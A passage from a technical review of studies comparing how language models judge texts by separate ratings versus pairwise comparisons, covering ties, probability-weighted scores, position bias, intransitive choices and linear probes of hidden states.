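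| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.36 |

The estimates matched or beat the comparisons every time, even though the comparisons used far more prompts. Each text appeared in about 20 to 38 pairs on average, depending on the trait. The model judged each pair in both orders, but each prompt covered two texts, so the comparisons took about 20 to 38 prompts per text, while each estimate took one. When the researchers doubled the number of pairs for the immigration texts, the results hardly changed.

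The two methods were closer on individual pairs. Qwen2.5-72B matched the human choices equally often with either method, at 77% for fear, 81% for negativity and 67% for grandstanding. The human choices may be too noisy to show a difference. A small model the researchers trained on all the available human comparisons reached only 78%, 81% and 68%, so there was little room for any method to do better.

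The comparisons did better on spacing. When the researchers measured how far each score was from the human score, Qwen2.5-72B's comparisons were more accurate for fear (an error of 0.16 against 0.20) and grandstanding (0.19 against 0.29), but not for negativity. Part of this advantage may come from the method, because the human scores are also Bradley-Terry scores, and two sets of scores from the same statistical model are likely to have similar spacing.

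When the researchers used the ratings as written, without weighting, comparisons gave better measurements than estimates. The same models can therefore appear better or worse at comparing, depending only on whether the researchers weight the ratings.

### Estimating probabilities

A second, weaker result sometimes counts against comparison. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained models to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given a short text. To get probabilities for many examples, they asked four open models to reason about each example and estimate its probability. When the estimates were far apart, they had another model score the quality of the reasoning and gave more weight to the better-reasoned estimates.

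The researchers also tried a labeling method that used pairwise comparisons. They chose the other method because it used additional computation most efficiently, which doesn't show that the comparisons were less accurate.

Comparisons were useful in training, though. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of statements to give the more plausible one a higher probability. Accuracy rose from 87.9% to 89.3% on COPA, a test that asks which of two causes or effects is more plausible. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it rose from 75.5% to 95.7%, but the training had included HellaSwag examples.

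In both tests the trained model still estimated each option separately. Similarly, on a smaller scale, comparisons helped in the story-point experiment when they were worked examples in a prompt that asked for a number. So a model can learn from comparisons even if it isn't good at making them.

### Chatbot answers

The largest advantage for comparison comes from Landesberg, who had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 and also compared the two answers in each pair, choosing one or calling a tie.

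| | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties at half credit | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the 20-point gap comes from ties. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score on 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it was right on 78.5% of these pairs. An improvement from 50% to 78.5% on about 60% of the pairs adds 17 points.

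The other 3 points or so come from pairs that GPT-5's scores did put in order. For the totals to add up, its comparisons must have been right on roughly 84% of these pairs, while the scores were right on 75%. Rounding alone can't produce this advantage, so the scores must contain some other error, or the comparisons must use other information.

Landesberg tried to test whether coarse scores were to blame by rounding them to 20 levels. The tie rate and the quality of the selected answers barely changed, which Landesberg takes as evidence that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. But GPT-5 had already used only about 20 different scores, so rounding could hardly have changed anything. The advantage on untied pairs is better evidence for the same conclusion.

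GPT-5's scores may also be unusually poor. Using separate scores alone, GPT-5 captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choice among four answers would bring on the full set of 5,000 prompts. On a sample of 500 prompts, the newer GPT-5.2 captured 69.4% and Llama-3.3-70B captured 18.6%. A comparison that looks much better than GPT-5's scores might therefore not look much better than GPT-5.2's.

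### Replies with one planted mistake

Ties explain more of the gap in *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can tell when a chatbot misuses what it knows about a user. In one example, a user looking for a degree says it must be entirely online, but later accepts a hybrid program. The good reply uses the newer preference, while the bad one still insists on online programs. The researchers wrote 403 such pairs of replies with a model's help, keeping the replies in each pair as similar as possible apart from the mistake.

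Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated each reply from 1 to 5 and also compared the two replies in both presentation orders. The comparisons were right 89.0% of the time. The ratings ranked 63.0% of pairs correctly, tied 35.9%, and ranked 1.1% incorrectly.

When the ratings differed between two replies, they were right about 98% of the time. With half credit for ties, their accuracy is 81%, and their gap with the comparisons shrinks from 26 points to 8. The comparisons could have gained those 8 points by being right on about 72% of the tied pairs, even if they did no better than the ratings on the rest. Unlike GPT-5's scores, these ratings fit the idea that a model compares the same magnitudes it rates and loses detail when it writes a number.

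These results also fit a different explanation. Because the two replies differ mainly in the planted mistake, a model that sees both can find the mistake by comparing them. A model that sees only the bad reply has to identify the online requirement as out of date without that help. Liu and colleagues make this point, and caution that high accuracy on comparisons doesn't mean that a model can judge a single reply. When models judged whether single replies were acceptable, Kimi K2.5 recognized 66.5% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 24.6% of the good ones.

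### Do different judges agree?

Someone who uses a model to rank chatbots also needs to know whether another model would rank them the same way. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this with about 350,000 judgments, most of them scores from 0 to 5.

Suppose a benchmark ranks chatbots by the average score that one judge gives their answers. Some questions happen to suit one chatbot, but with enough questions that kind of luck averages out. If the judge has an unusual liking for one chatbot's style, however, it will favor that chatbot on every question, and adding questions won't help. This puts a ceiling on how reliable a ranking from a single judge can be:

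ceiling = V / (V + U)

Here V is the variance in the chatbots' scores that all judges share, and U is the variance that comes from individual judges favoring particular chatbots. If V is three times U, the ceiling is 0.75 no matter how many questions the benchmark has. A ceiling of 1 would mean that the choice of judge does not affect how the chatbots compare.

| Method and judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|
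| Scores, nine judges including weak and old ones | 0.600 to 0.792 |
| Scores, six current judges | 0.798 to 0.929 |
| Comparisons, four judges | 0.986 |
| Comparisons, four judges, without the 2023 chatbots | 0.954 to 0.974 |

The ranges for scores cover four sets of questions. For the comparisons, the judges chose between each chatbot's answer and one from GPT-4o mini, and saw each pair in both orders. Anand concludes that asking which answer is better works much better than asking how good an answer is.

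The advantage of comparisons over scores is probably real, but smaller than Anand suggests. The test of comparisons covered only 11 chatbots and about 20 questions, and without the 2023 chatbots the lower end of one uncertainty range is 0.824. Anand writes that this is still above every ceiling measured for scores, which is true for the nine judges, but with the six current ones, three of the four ceilings are higher.

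Some of the difference may also come from how judges use the scale. If one judge gives three chatbots 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 2.8, 3 and 3.2, they agree about the order, but the formula counts the difference in spread as disagreement. This cannot happen when judges only choose between two answers, because those choices have no spread.

Better pointwise prompts can also raise the ceiling. When Anand switched one benchmark from the general prompt to its own prompt, which has a 1–10 scale and includes reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. But a high ceiling means only that judges agree, and judges who all preferred longer answers would agree very well even if their judgments were wrong.

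### How hard is an exam question?

The difficulty of an exam question can be measured by how many people get it wrong, but the text doesn't state it, and rating it also requires some idea of who is taking the exam. That should favor comparison, and it did in an early test by Raina and Gales (2024), reported by Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*. ChatGPT-3.5's ratings of 658 reading-comprehension questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.183 with true difficulty. A ranking from its comparisons had a correlation of 0.404, slightly better than a model trained on about 100,000 questions of known level.

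Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with six open models on questions from two American medical licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. Each model rated every question once, from 0 to 100, and compared each question with at least 40 others, in both orders. The researchers pooled the choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

Pooled comparisons did better for all six models on the USMLE and for five of the six on the PANCE, but they used about 40 times as many prompts. So that single comparisons can be judged against ratings, the table uses the formula applied earlier to story points to convert each model's USMLE correlation into an approximate pair accuracy for its ratings. This conversion is rough and is not in the paper.

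| Model | Correlation, ratings | Correlation, pooled comparisons | Pair accuracy implied by ratings | Accuracy of single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.424 | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.263 | 0.396 | 58.9% | 61.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.288 | 0.342 | 59.7% | 59.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.239 | 0.294 | 58.0% | 57.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 | 0.232 | 54.5% | 57.7% |
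| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.174 | 52.6% | 56.0% |

On single pairs, comparisons beat ratings by less than 2 points on average, and the same calculation for the PANCE gives about 1.5. Even these figures may overstate the advantage, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and gave half credit when the two answers conflicted. Much of the advantage in the rankings therefore comes from pooling many comparisons, each only slightly better than a pair of ratings.

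Most models got about 95% of the benefit of pooling from 10 to 15 comparisons per question, rather than all 40. With only five comparisons, or about five prompts per question, comparisons beat ratings for all six models on the USMLE but for only three on the PANCE. Adding comparisons didn't help a model that judged poorly. Gemma 3's correlation on the PANCE stayed at about 0.06 from 5 comparisons per question to 40, while its single ratings reached 0.154.

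Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, did well with ratings alone. On questions held back for testing, its single rating per question correlated with true difficulty at 0.443 and 0.488. The open models' best results, 0.447 and 0.494, came from combining comparisons with the models' own attempts at the questions and simple features such as length. The researchers asked Claude only for ratings, so its comparisons might have done even better.

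### Why written ratings lose detail

Models don't use a rating scale evenly. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Llama-3.3-70B rated most of the advertisements either 1 or 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Training text may encourage this. In Dolma, a large public training dataset, "25 percent" occurs about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" each occur about one million times. Wang and colleagues also note that models asked for probabilities repeatedly give a few common values, such as 10% and 75%.

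A finer scale doesn't necessarily make a model's ratings more informative. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, where GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. They measured how often the preferred answer got a higher rating and how often it got a higher or equal one; the difference is the tie rate.

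On a scale from 1 to 5, tie rates ranged from 42.5% for Llama3-70B to 69.0% for InternLM2.5-20B. Averaged over the 12 models, ties fell from 53% on this scale to 36% on a scale from 1 to 10. But accuracy, calculated from the published figures with half credit for ties, rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. The finer scale separated many pairs that had been tied, but put them in the right order only slightly more than half the time. The researchers sampled the ratings at a temperature of 0.7, so some of these new differences were random.

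The probability-weighted score can separate texts that receive the same written rating, because the probabilities behind that rating can differ. This can work even when the model is almost certain of its rating. Suppose it gives 99.9% to a rating of 8 for each of two advertisements, and the remaining 0.1% to 9 for the first and to 6 for the second. It would write 8 for both, but the weighted scores are 8.001 and 7.998, which are almost identical but still rank the first advertisement higher. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B's scores for the advertisements stayed bunched near a few values after weighting, yet even without examples in the prompt they had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking.

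Weighting helps only if these small probabilities reflect the quality being judged. Girrbach and colleagues tested weighting on ten collections of answer pairs, along with two other ways of getting a number from the model. One was to ask the model whether an answer is good and use the probability of "yes". The other was to estimate quality from the hidden state just before the model writes its rating, using a linear probe trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average pair accuracies, with ties between written ratings broken at random.

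| Model | Written rating | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79% to 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

Weighting added 4 to 6 points for three of the models, but Qwen3-14B lost 10. Its other results show that it could still judge the answers, but the probabilities it gave to the less likely ratings were misleading. Weighted scores therefore need testing on each model before use.

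Weighting the scores hardly improved their match with people's or GPT-4's ratings of single answers. For Phi-4, the average correlation was 0.59 with and without weighting. This is expected if weighting mainly restores small differences, which matter when two answers are close but have little effect on a correlation over answers that range from poor to excellent.

The probe's results need more caution because it was trained on labeled pairs and the other methods were not. On JudgeBench, a collection of hard questions, Phi-4's probe was right on 88% of pairs, compared with 59% for written ratings. On another collection, UltraFeedback, the probe got 67% or 68% and written ratings got 76%. If the probe were only reading the model's upcoming rating more precisely, it should not have done so much worse than written ratings on UltraFeedback. It may have learned other signs of quality that suited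 some collections better than others.

Many commercial models also return too few token probabilities to compute the weighted score. In the study of political texts, GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens left out at least one of the nine possible ratings for more than 90% of texts. Researchers can still approximate the weighted score by asking for the rating many times at temperature 1 and averaging the answers.

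### Sorting the results

The table puts these studies beside the earlier ones on story points and rivers. It leaves out Anand's, which measures agreement rather than accuracy.

| What the models judged | Ties among estimates | Were comparisons pooled? | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political texts, weighted scores | Almost none | Yes | Estimates, or no difference |
| Chatbot answers, GPT-5 | 59.8% | No | Comparisons, by 20 points |
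| Replies with a planted mistake | 35.9% | No | Comparisons, by 8 points |
| Difficulty of exam questions | Not reported | Yes | Comparisons, by less than 2 points on single pairs |
| Story points | Not reported | No | Estimates |
| Rivers, cities and other facts | Not reported | No | Estimates |

In the studies of texts, the share of pairs given the same rating best explains when comparison beats direct rating. Comparison won by the widest margin where GPT-5 gave most pairs the same score, and it lost its advantage where weighting had removed nearly all the ties. The political texts are the best evidence, because the same models' written ratings did worse than comparisons there, while their weighted ratings did as well or better.

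The number of prompts explains some of the results for exam questions, where the rankings from comparisons used about 40 times as many prompts as the ratings. But using more prompts isn't always enough, since the comparisons of political texts had a similar advantage and still didn't beat the ratings.

Examples in the prompt helped both methods with the political texts, sometimes by a lot. For fear about immigration, five examples raised the correlation for Qwen2.5-32B's estimates from 0.71 to 0.85 and for its comparisons from 0.68 to 0.85. But its estimates were slightly ahead on all three traits even without examples, so examples don't explain why the estimates were competitive.

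None of this explains why GPT-5's comparisons were more accurate on pairs it had scored differently, or why estimates were more accurate than comparisons for story points and rivers. Ties lower the accuracy of estimates there too, unless the researchers exclude them. If comparisons are still less accurate, something must go wrong when the model sees both items, such as a bias toward whichever comes first.

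How closely the paired items are related might also matter. Landesberg's pairs were two answers to the same prompt, and Liu and colleagues' pairs were two replies to the same request. Putting such texts side by side shows where they differ. This doesn't help with two rivers or two unrelated software tasks, and the model has to assess each one in full before it can choose. The exam questions were mostly unrelated too, and there a single comparison was barely better than two ratings. These results fit the explanation, but the studies also differ in their models, prompts and scales, and none tested the same judge on related and unrelated pairs of otherwise similar texts.

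## Errors that arise when two items are shown together

In a pairwise prompt, the model reads each item alongside another, one of the two has to come first, and the model usually has to pick a winner even if it can barely tell them apart. Each of these conditions can cause errors that separate estimates avoid. Most of the evidence comes from models that judge chatbot answers, but the same errors could explain why comparisons did worse than estimates for story points and rivers.

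### Attractive but irrelevant features

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their judgment when an answer gains an appealing feature unrelated to its quality. The features were a confident tone, dense and wordy language, and an overly agreeable manner. Four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that six older chatbots had answered. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to add one of the features, with instructions not to alter or correct its content, and the four models judged the pair again.

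The models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but the order of their separate scores switched only 9% of the time. The gap was similar for all three features and for small and large models.

Some of the rewrites may have been real improvements, since no program can check the quality of an MT-Bench answer. The researchers' other dataset avoids this problem by using 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. The models had to judge only whether the answers followed the rules. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the models gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of pairs. In direct comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

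Scores can also look robust because they are too coarse to show a bias. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that SQ-LLM, a model that judges speech, gave louder recordings the same scores as the originals but chose the louder version in 59% of comparisons.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer followed all the formatting rules and the other broke some of them. When they made the worse answer sound more confident, the larger models' comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The confident tone hardly affected the scores these models gave each answer separately, which ordered the pairs about as well as before. Coarse scores don't explain this result, because the scores were fine enough to pick out the better answer.

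### Judging each item before comparing

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar weakness and proposed a remedy called PREPAIR. The model first assesses each answer in a separate prompt, then receives both answers and both assessments and picks the better answer.

The tests of PREPAIR used 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it, and ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. Each table cell gives the accuracy of separate scores, comparisons, and comparisons with PREPAIR, in that order.

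| Model | Adversarial pairs | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% / 36.1% / 54.2% | 51.6% / 60.7% / 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% / 68.0% / 78.1% | 61.7% / 67.2% / 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% / 77.7% / 80.9% | 54.6% / 67.9% / 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 85.9% / 86.2% | 52.3% / 69.4% / 69.5% |

On adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing when comparing answers, so the attractive answers must have misled it. GPT-4o scored only 2 points lower when comparing, so stronger models may be less vulnerable.

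The advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers used probability-weighted scores for the adversarial pairs but written scores for the ordinary pairs, and written scores tie far more often. Weighted scores might have narrowed the gap on the ordinary pairs.

PREPAIR raised accuracy on adversarial pairs by an average of 11 points across six models, an average relative improvement of 24.48%. When the models wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less than 2 points, compared with 18 under PREPAIR. Most of PREPAIR's gain for that model therefore came from reading each answer alone, not from the extra reasoning. GPT-4o did equally well with both versions.

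A model can correctly identify a flaw in an answer and still choose that answer. The researchers read the model's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons, and 64 of them accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer.

### Choosing between near-equals

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how stable a choice is when both items are good. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged 29 pairs of answers at temperature 1, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer 50 times. The flip rate is the share of a pair's comparisons that differ from its most common outcome.

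The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge had eight pairs above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which was possible only because the prompt allowed ties. With two possible outcomes, the rate can't exceed 50%.

The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper concludes that comparison amplifies differences in quality that don't exist. But its statistical test checked whether one set of answers scored higher across all the questions, not whether the two answers to each question differed.

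The paper's figures suggest that many of the paired answers differed in score by more than chance would explain. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so two averages of 50 scores should differ by only about 0.1 points by chance. The actual gaps were two to four times as large. Together with the low median flip rates, this suggests that comparisons can detect small differences fairly consistently. A consistent choice could still reflect an irrelevant preference, and the study can't rule that out without correct answers.

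Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%, but a choice that is stable under one wording of the prompt may change under another. When the researcher reworded the prompt at the default temperature, the most common outcome changed in 5 of 20 tests.

### Conflicts with the model's own scores

A comparison can also conflict with the scores that the same model gives separately. In their work on *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues write C = 1 if the comparison favors answer x, −1 if it favors y and 0 for a tie. With separate scores Sₓ and Sᵧ, their definition of a conflict amounts to

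sgn(Sₓ − Sᵧ) ≠ C

On a scale from 1 to 5, scores conflicted with pairwise preferences in 28.0% of pairs for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Many of these conflicts aren't contradictions, because giving both answers a 4 and then preferring one also counts as a conflict. Probability-weighted scores on a finer scale lowered the rates to 22.6% and 29.2%, much as they did for Llama-3.1-70B.

Ties also complicate the results of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 models judged six answers to each of 650 questions. Six chatbots of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. GPT-5's comparisons agreed with its scores on 78% of the easy pairs but only 42% of the hard ones. For one version of DeepSeek-V3, agreement on the hard pairs was 20%.

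Two methods that each picked a winner at random would agree half the time. Agreement of 20% therefore probably reflects many ties, which the measure counts as disagreement if the other method picks a winner. Measuring how often a model contradicts itself would require the figures for untied pairs alone.

### Noise and cycles

Comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose a model prefers answer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more detailed. A model that always compared one fixed magnitude per answer could not produce this cycle.

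Noisy comparisons can produce cycles by chance, mostly among items with similar magnitudes. The table shows how often cycles would occur under the Bradley-Terry model for three evenly spaced items.

| Gap between neighboring scores | Chance of ordering neighbors correctly | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 3% |

A cycle among three items can run in either direction, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions are equally likely whatever the gaps between items, because the score differences around the cycle add up to zero. Over many repetitions, a language model with one stable magnitude per item should therefore produce both equally often. If one direction is consistently more common, the language model must be using something else. The wording needs to vary between repetitions,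 because at temperature 0 an identical prompt will usually reproduce the same accidental cycle.

Wang and colleagues define intransitivity more broadly. They include cases where a model prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie, and cases where it ties A with B and B with C but not A with C.

Ties can violate transitivity even when the magnitudes are perfectly stable. If three answers have magnitudes of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, and the model calls a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5, it will tie the neighbors but prefer the third answer to the first. Brocai and Becker report that ties accounted for 85% to 90% of the violations that Wang and colleagues found, so most of those violations are weak evidence against each answer having a single magnitude.

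The published rates also depend on how many answers researchers group together. GPT-4o's choices broke the rule in 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five. A set of four contains four triples and a set of five contains ten, so both figures correspond to violations in roughly 3% of triples.

### Whether inconsistencies gather on close pairs

If noise causes the inconsistencies, they should occur mostly between items of similar quality. Brocai and Becker found this pattern in all six models they tested, both on the school texts and on 200 graded student essays. Each model kept its choice more often after the order was swapped when the two texts differed more in quality.

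None of the models produced a cycle without ties. However, the researchers treated any choice that changed with the order of the items as a tie, which removed many of the unstable choices that could have formed cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo made intransitive choices on 4.0% of questions when the answers came from three chatbots of clearly different strength, and on 8.5% when the chatbots were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in both cases, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. On more than 96% of questions, at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three choices changed when the two answers swapped places.

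Stronger models also give inconsistent judgments when the order of two answers is swapped, especially on hard pairs. In the study by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5 on 14% and 44%. Graduate students were inconsistent on 15% and 33%, but different students judged the two orders, so the student figures include disagreements between people.

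These results fit noise around a single magnitude, but they also fit a model that changes its criteria from one pair to the next. An answer that is better in every respect wins whichever criterion the model uses, so changing criteria can affect the choice only when each answer is better in some respects. This is more common among answers of similar quality. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo made some intransitive choices even where the order of the answers had affected none of the three comparisons, so position bias alone can't explain those choices.

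Feng and colleagues favor the explanation that the judge's criteria shift from pair to pair, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had the judge write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. Inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11%. But swapping two answers doesn't change which answers are in the pair, so criteria that depend on the pair can't easily explain inconsistency between orders. Since that inconsistency fell the most, written criteria probably help in some more general way.

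### What swapping the order repairs

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and combine the results. In the simplest case, the model adds a fixed bonus b to whichever item comes first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing item A (the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it) are then

s_A − s_B + b when A comes first

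s_A − s_B − b when B comes first

Averaging the log-odds of choosing A over both orders gives s_A − s_B, because the bonus for coming first cancels out. For example, if A's score is higher by 0.5 and the bonus is 2, the model chooses A with a probability of 92% when A comes first and 18% when it comes second. These probabilities average 55%, which correctly favors A. But at temperature 0 the model would choose whichever item came first, and many researchers would record the contradictory choices as a tie.

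Wang and colleagues' baseline presented each pair in both orders and recorded contradictory choices as ties. When they instead added up the probabilities from the two orders, the share of four-answer sets with an intransitive choice fell from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o and from 32.4% to 8.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Many of the original violations therefore came from how the baseline combined the two orders.

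A model with a strong order bias can still produce a useful ranking when its choices from both orders are combined. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B changed its choice on 78% of pairs when Brocai and Becker swapped the order, always favoring the text that came first. A ranking pooled from its comparisons still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano, which changed its choice on 22% of pairs, reached 0.69. Gemma's few stable choices were mostly on pairs that were far apart, and those were enough to recover much of the ranking.

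Running both orders would work better than applying a fixed correction for each model, because the position a model prefers can depend on the task. Among the choices that changed with the order, GPT-5.4-mini favored the first text 97% of the time for readability but 3% for essay quality.

Swapping can't remove an error that stays the same in both orders. A confident tone, for example, is just as noticeable in either position. Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both orders, and their comparisons still switched to the rewritten answer 35% of the time. Swapping also does little for a judge that can hardly tell the items apart. In tests by Xu and colleagues, swapping reduced GPT-4 Turbo's intransitive choices by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

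Scoring items separately can also produce an order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each, some models favor scores near the start of the list and others favor those near the end. If the list stays the same for every item, no item gains an advantage from its place in the prompt, but the bias can still bunch the scores together and cause ties.

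### Subtle differences

Despite these errors, comparison might still be the better method when two items differ only slightly. In the study by Landesberg, GPT-5 compared pairs of items that it had scored equally when rating them separately. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for small differences in quality to 94.1% for large ones, compared with the 50% expected from breaking ties at random.

That is a strong argument against relying on coarse written scores, but a weaker one against judging items separately in general. For political texts, probability-weighted scores did at least as well as comparisons. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) studied models that review academic papers. It found that comparison's advantage came from where it placed papers on the scale rather than how it ordered them, and that the advantage disappeared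 after recalibration.

A model that is sensitive to subtle differences will also respond to irrelevant ones. Showing it two replies together helps when they differ mainly in one planted mistake, but can mislead it when the worse reply sounds more confident. Two rivers or two unrelated software tasks differ in many irrelevant ways, including fame and description length, and any of these could affect the model's comparison.

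## Whether models hold magnitudes internally

A model that picks the wrong river or backlog item in a pairwise prompt might still have computed a good magnitude for each one. Its answers alone can't show whether it did, but researchers can examine the hidden states of any model they run themselves. Their main tool is the linear probe, a linear function trained to predict a quantity from a hidden state. The evidence differs between numbers that appear in the prompt, such as 580, and properties that the model has to supply itself, such as a person's birth year.

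### How to train and test a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether Mistral-7B represents the size of 580. When the model reads the last token of the number, each layer produces a hidden state of 4,096 values, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. A linear probe multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate of log₂(size) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The probe predicts the logarithm so that an error of 10% counts equally for 580 and for 5 million. To find the weights and the constant b, the researcher

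1. runs the model on thousands of prompts containing different numbers and saves the hidden states,
2. calculates, for each layer, the weights that bring the estimates closest to the true values, with a penalty for large weights,
3. uses a second set of prompts to pick the layer whose probe works best, and
4. measures that probe's accuracy on a third set.

The model itself stays the same throughout.

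A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set perfectly whatever the hidden states contain, so probes need to be tested on new prompts. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained probes on only 26 numbers, and the probes fitted perfectly at every layer.

Researchers also check that a probe does poorly when the hidden states shouldn't contain the number it is trained to predict. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained some probes to predict a random number that had as many digits as the numbers in the prompt but didn't appear there. These probes did worse than the ones trained to predict the real numbers, so the real numbers' values must have come from the hidden states.

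### Why success doesn't show use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. If a prompt contains "580", hidden states that preserve the text must also preserve the number's value. As *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* points out, the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the value. A linear probe is a good test of this because it can do very little calculation of its own.

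*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that, in image models that count objects, information can be present in the hidden states without affecting the answer. Probes could read the count from the objects' hidden states in the last layer, but replacing those states no longer changed the model's answer. Replacing the objects' hidden states in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

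A probe can also pick up something other than its target. *Position* (2024) describes a probe that was trained to predict inflation from the hidden states of a model for central-bank statements, but that also responded to sentences about birds. As one remedy, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes predicting the hidden states from several known features at once, which helps to separate the contributions of features that tend to occur together.

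*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in hidden states. The survey cautions that researchers still need to consider what they can justifiably conclude from the presence of that information.

### Numbers written in the prompt

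Zhu's team gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Linear probes' estimates of both numbers correlated highly with the true values, even at the first layer, and were best in the middle layers. But at every layer, fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of the true number.

The researchers then tested whether Mistral-7B used these values. While the model added 5678 and 1234, they replaced some of its hidden states with ones from a run in which the first number was 9999. Replacing the hidden states for all four digits gave 11233, which is 9999 + 1234. Replacing only those for the last digit gave 6913, which is 5679 + 1234.

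A probe can read the whole value, 9999, from the hidden state at that last digit. If the model had used this value in its sum, the answer would have been 11233 again, so it seems to have used the digits instead. A probe can also read the value at every later position in the prompt, but replacing the hidden states there had almost no effect, except at the last token.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues pushed the hidden states in the direction that corresponded to larger answers in a probe trained to read the model's answer. When they did this in six consecutive middle layers, the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the model gave 12515 instead of 6455. The direction therefore affects the answer, but the test doesn't show that it sets the answer precisely.

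Models may hold numbers more exactly than linear probes suggest. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe that describes a number by its position on many waves of different lengths, much as the hour and minute hands of a clock give an exact time. For whole numbers below 1,000, the probe usually identified the exact number more than 90% of the time, including numbers left out of the probe's training. Such a code could support comparison, but it isn't a simple scale on which larger numbers lie further along.

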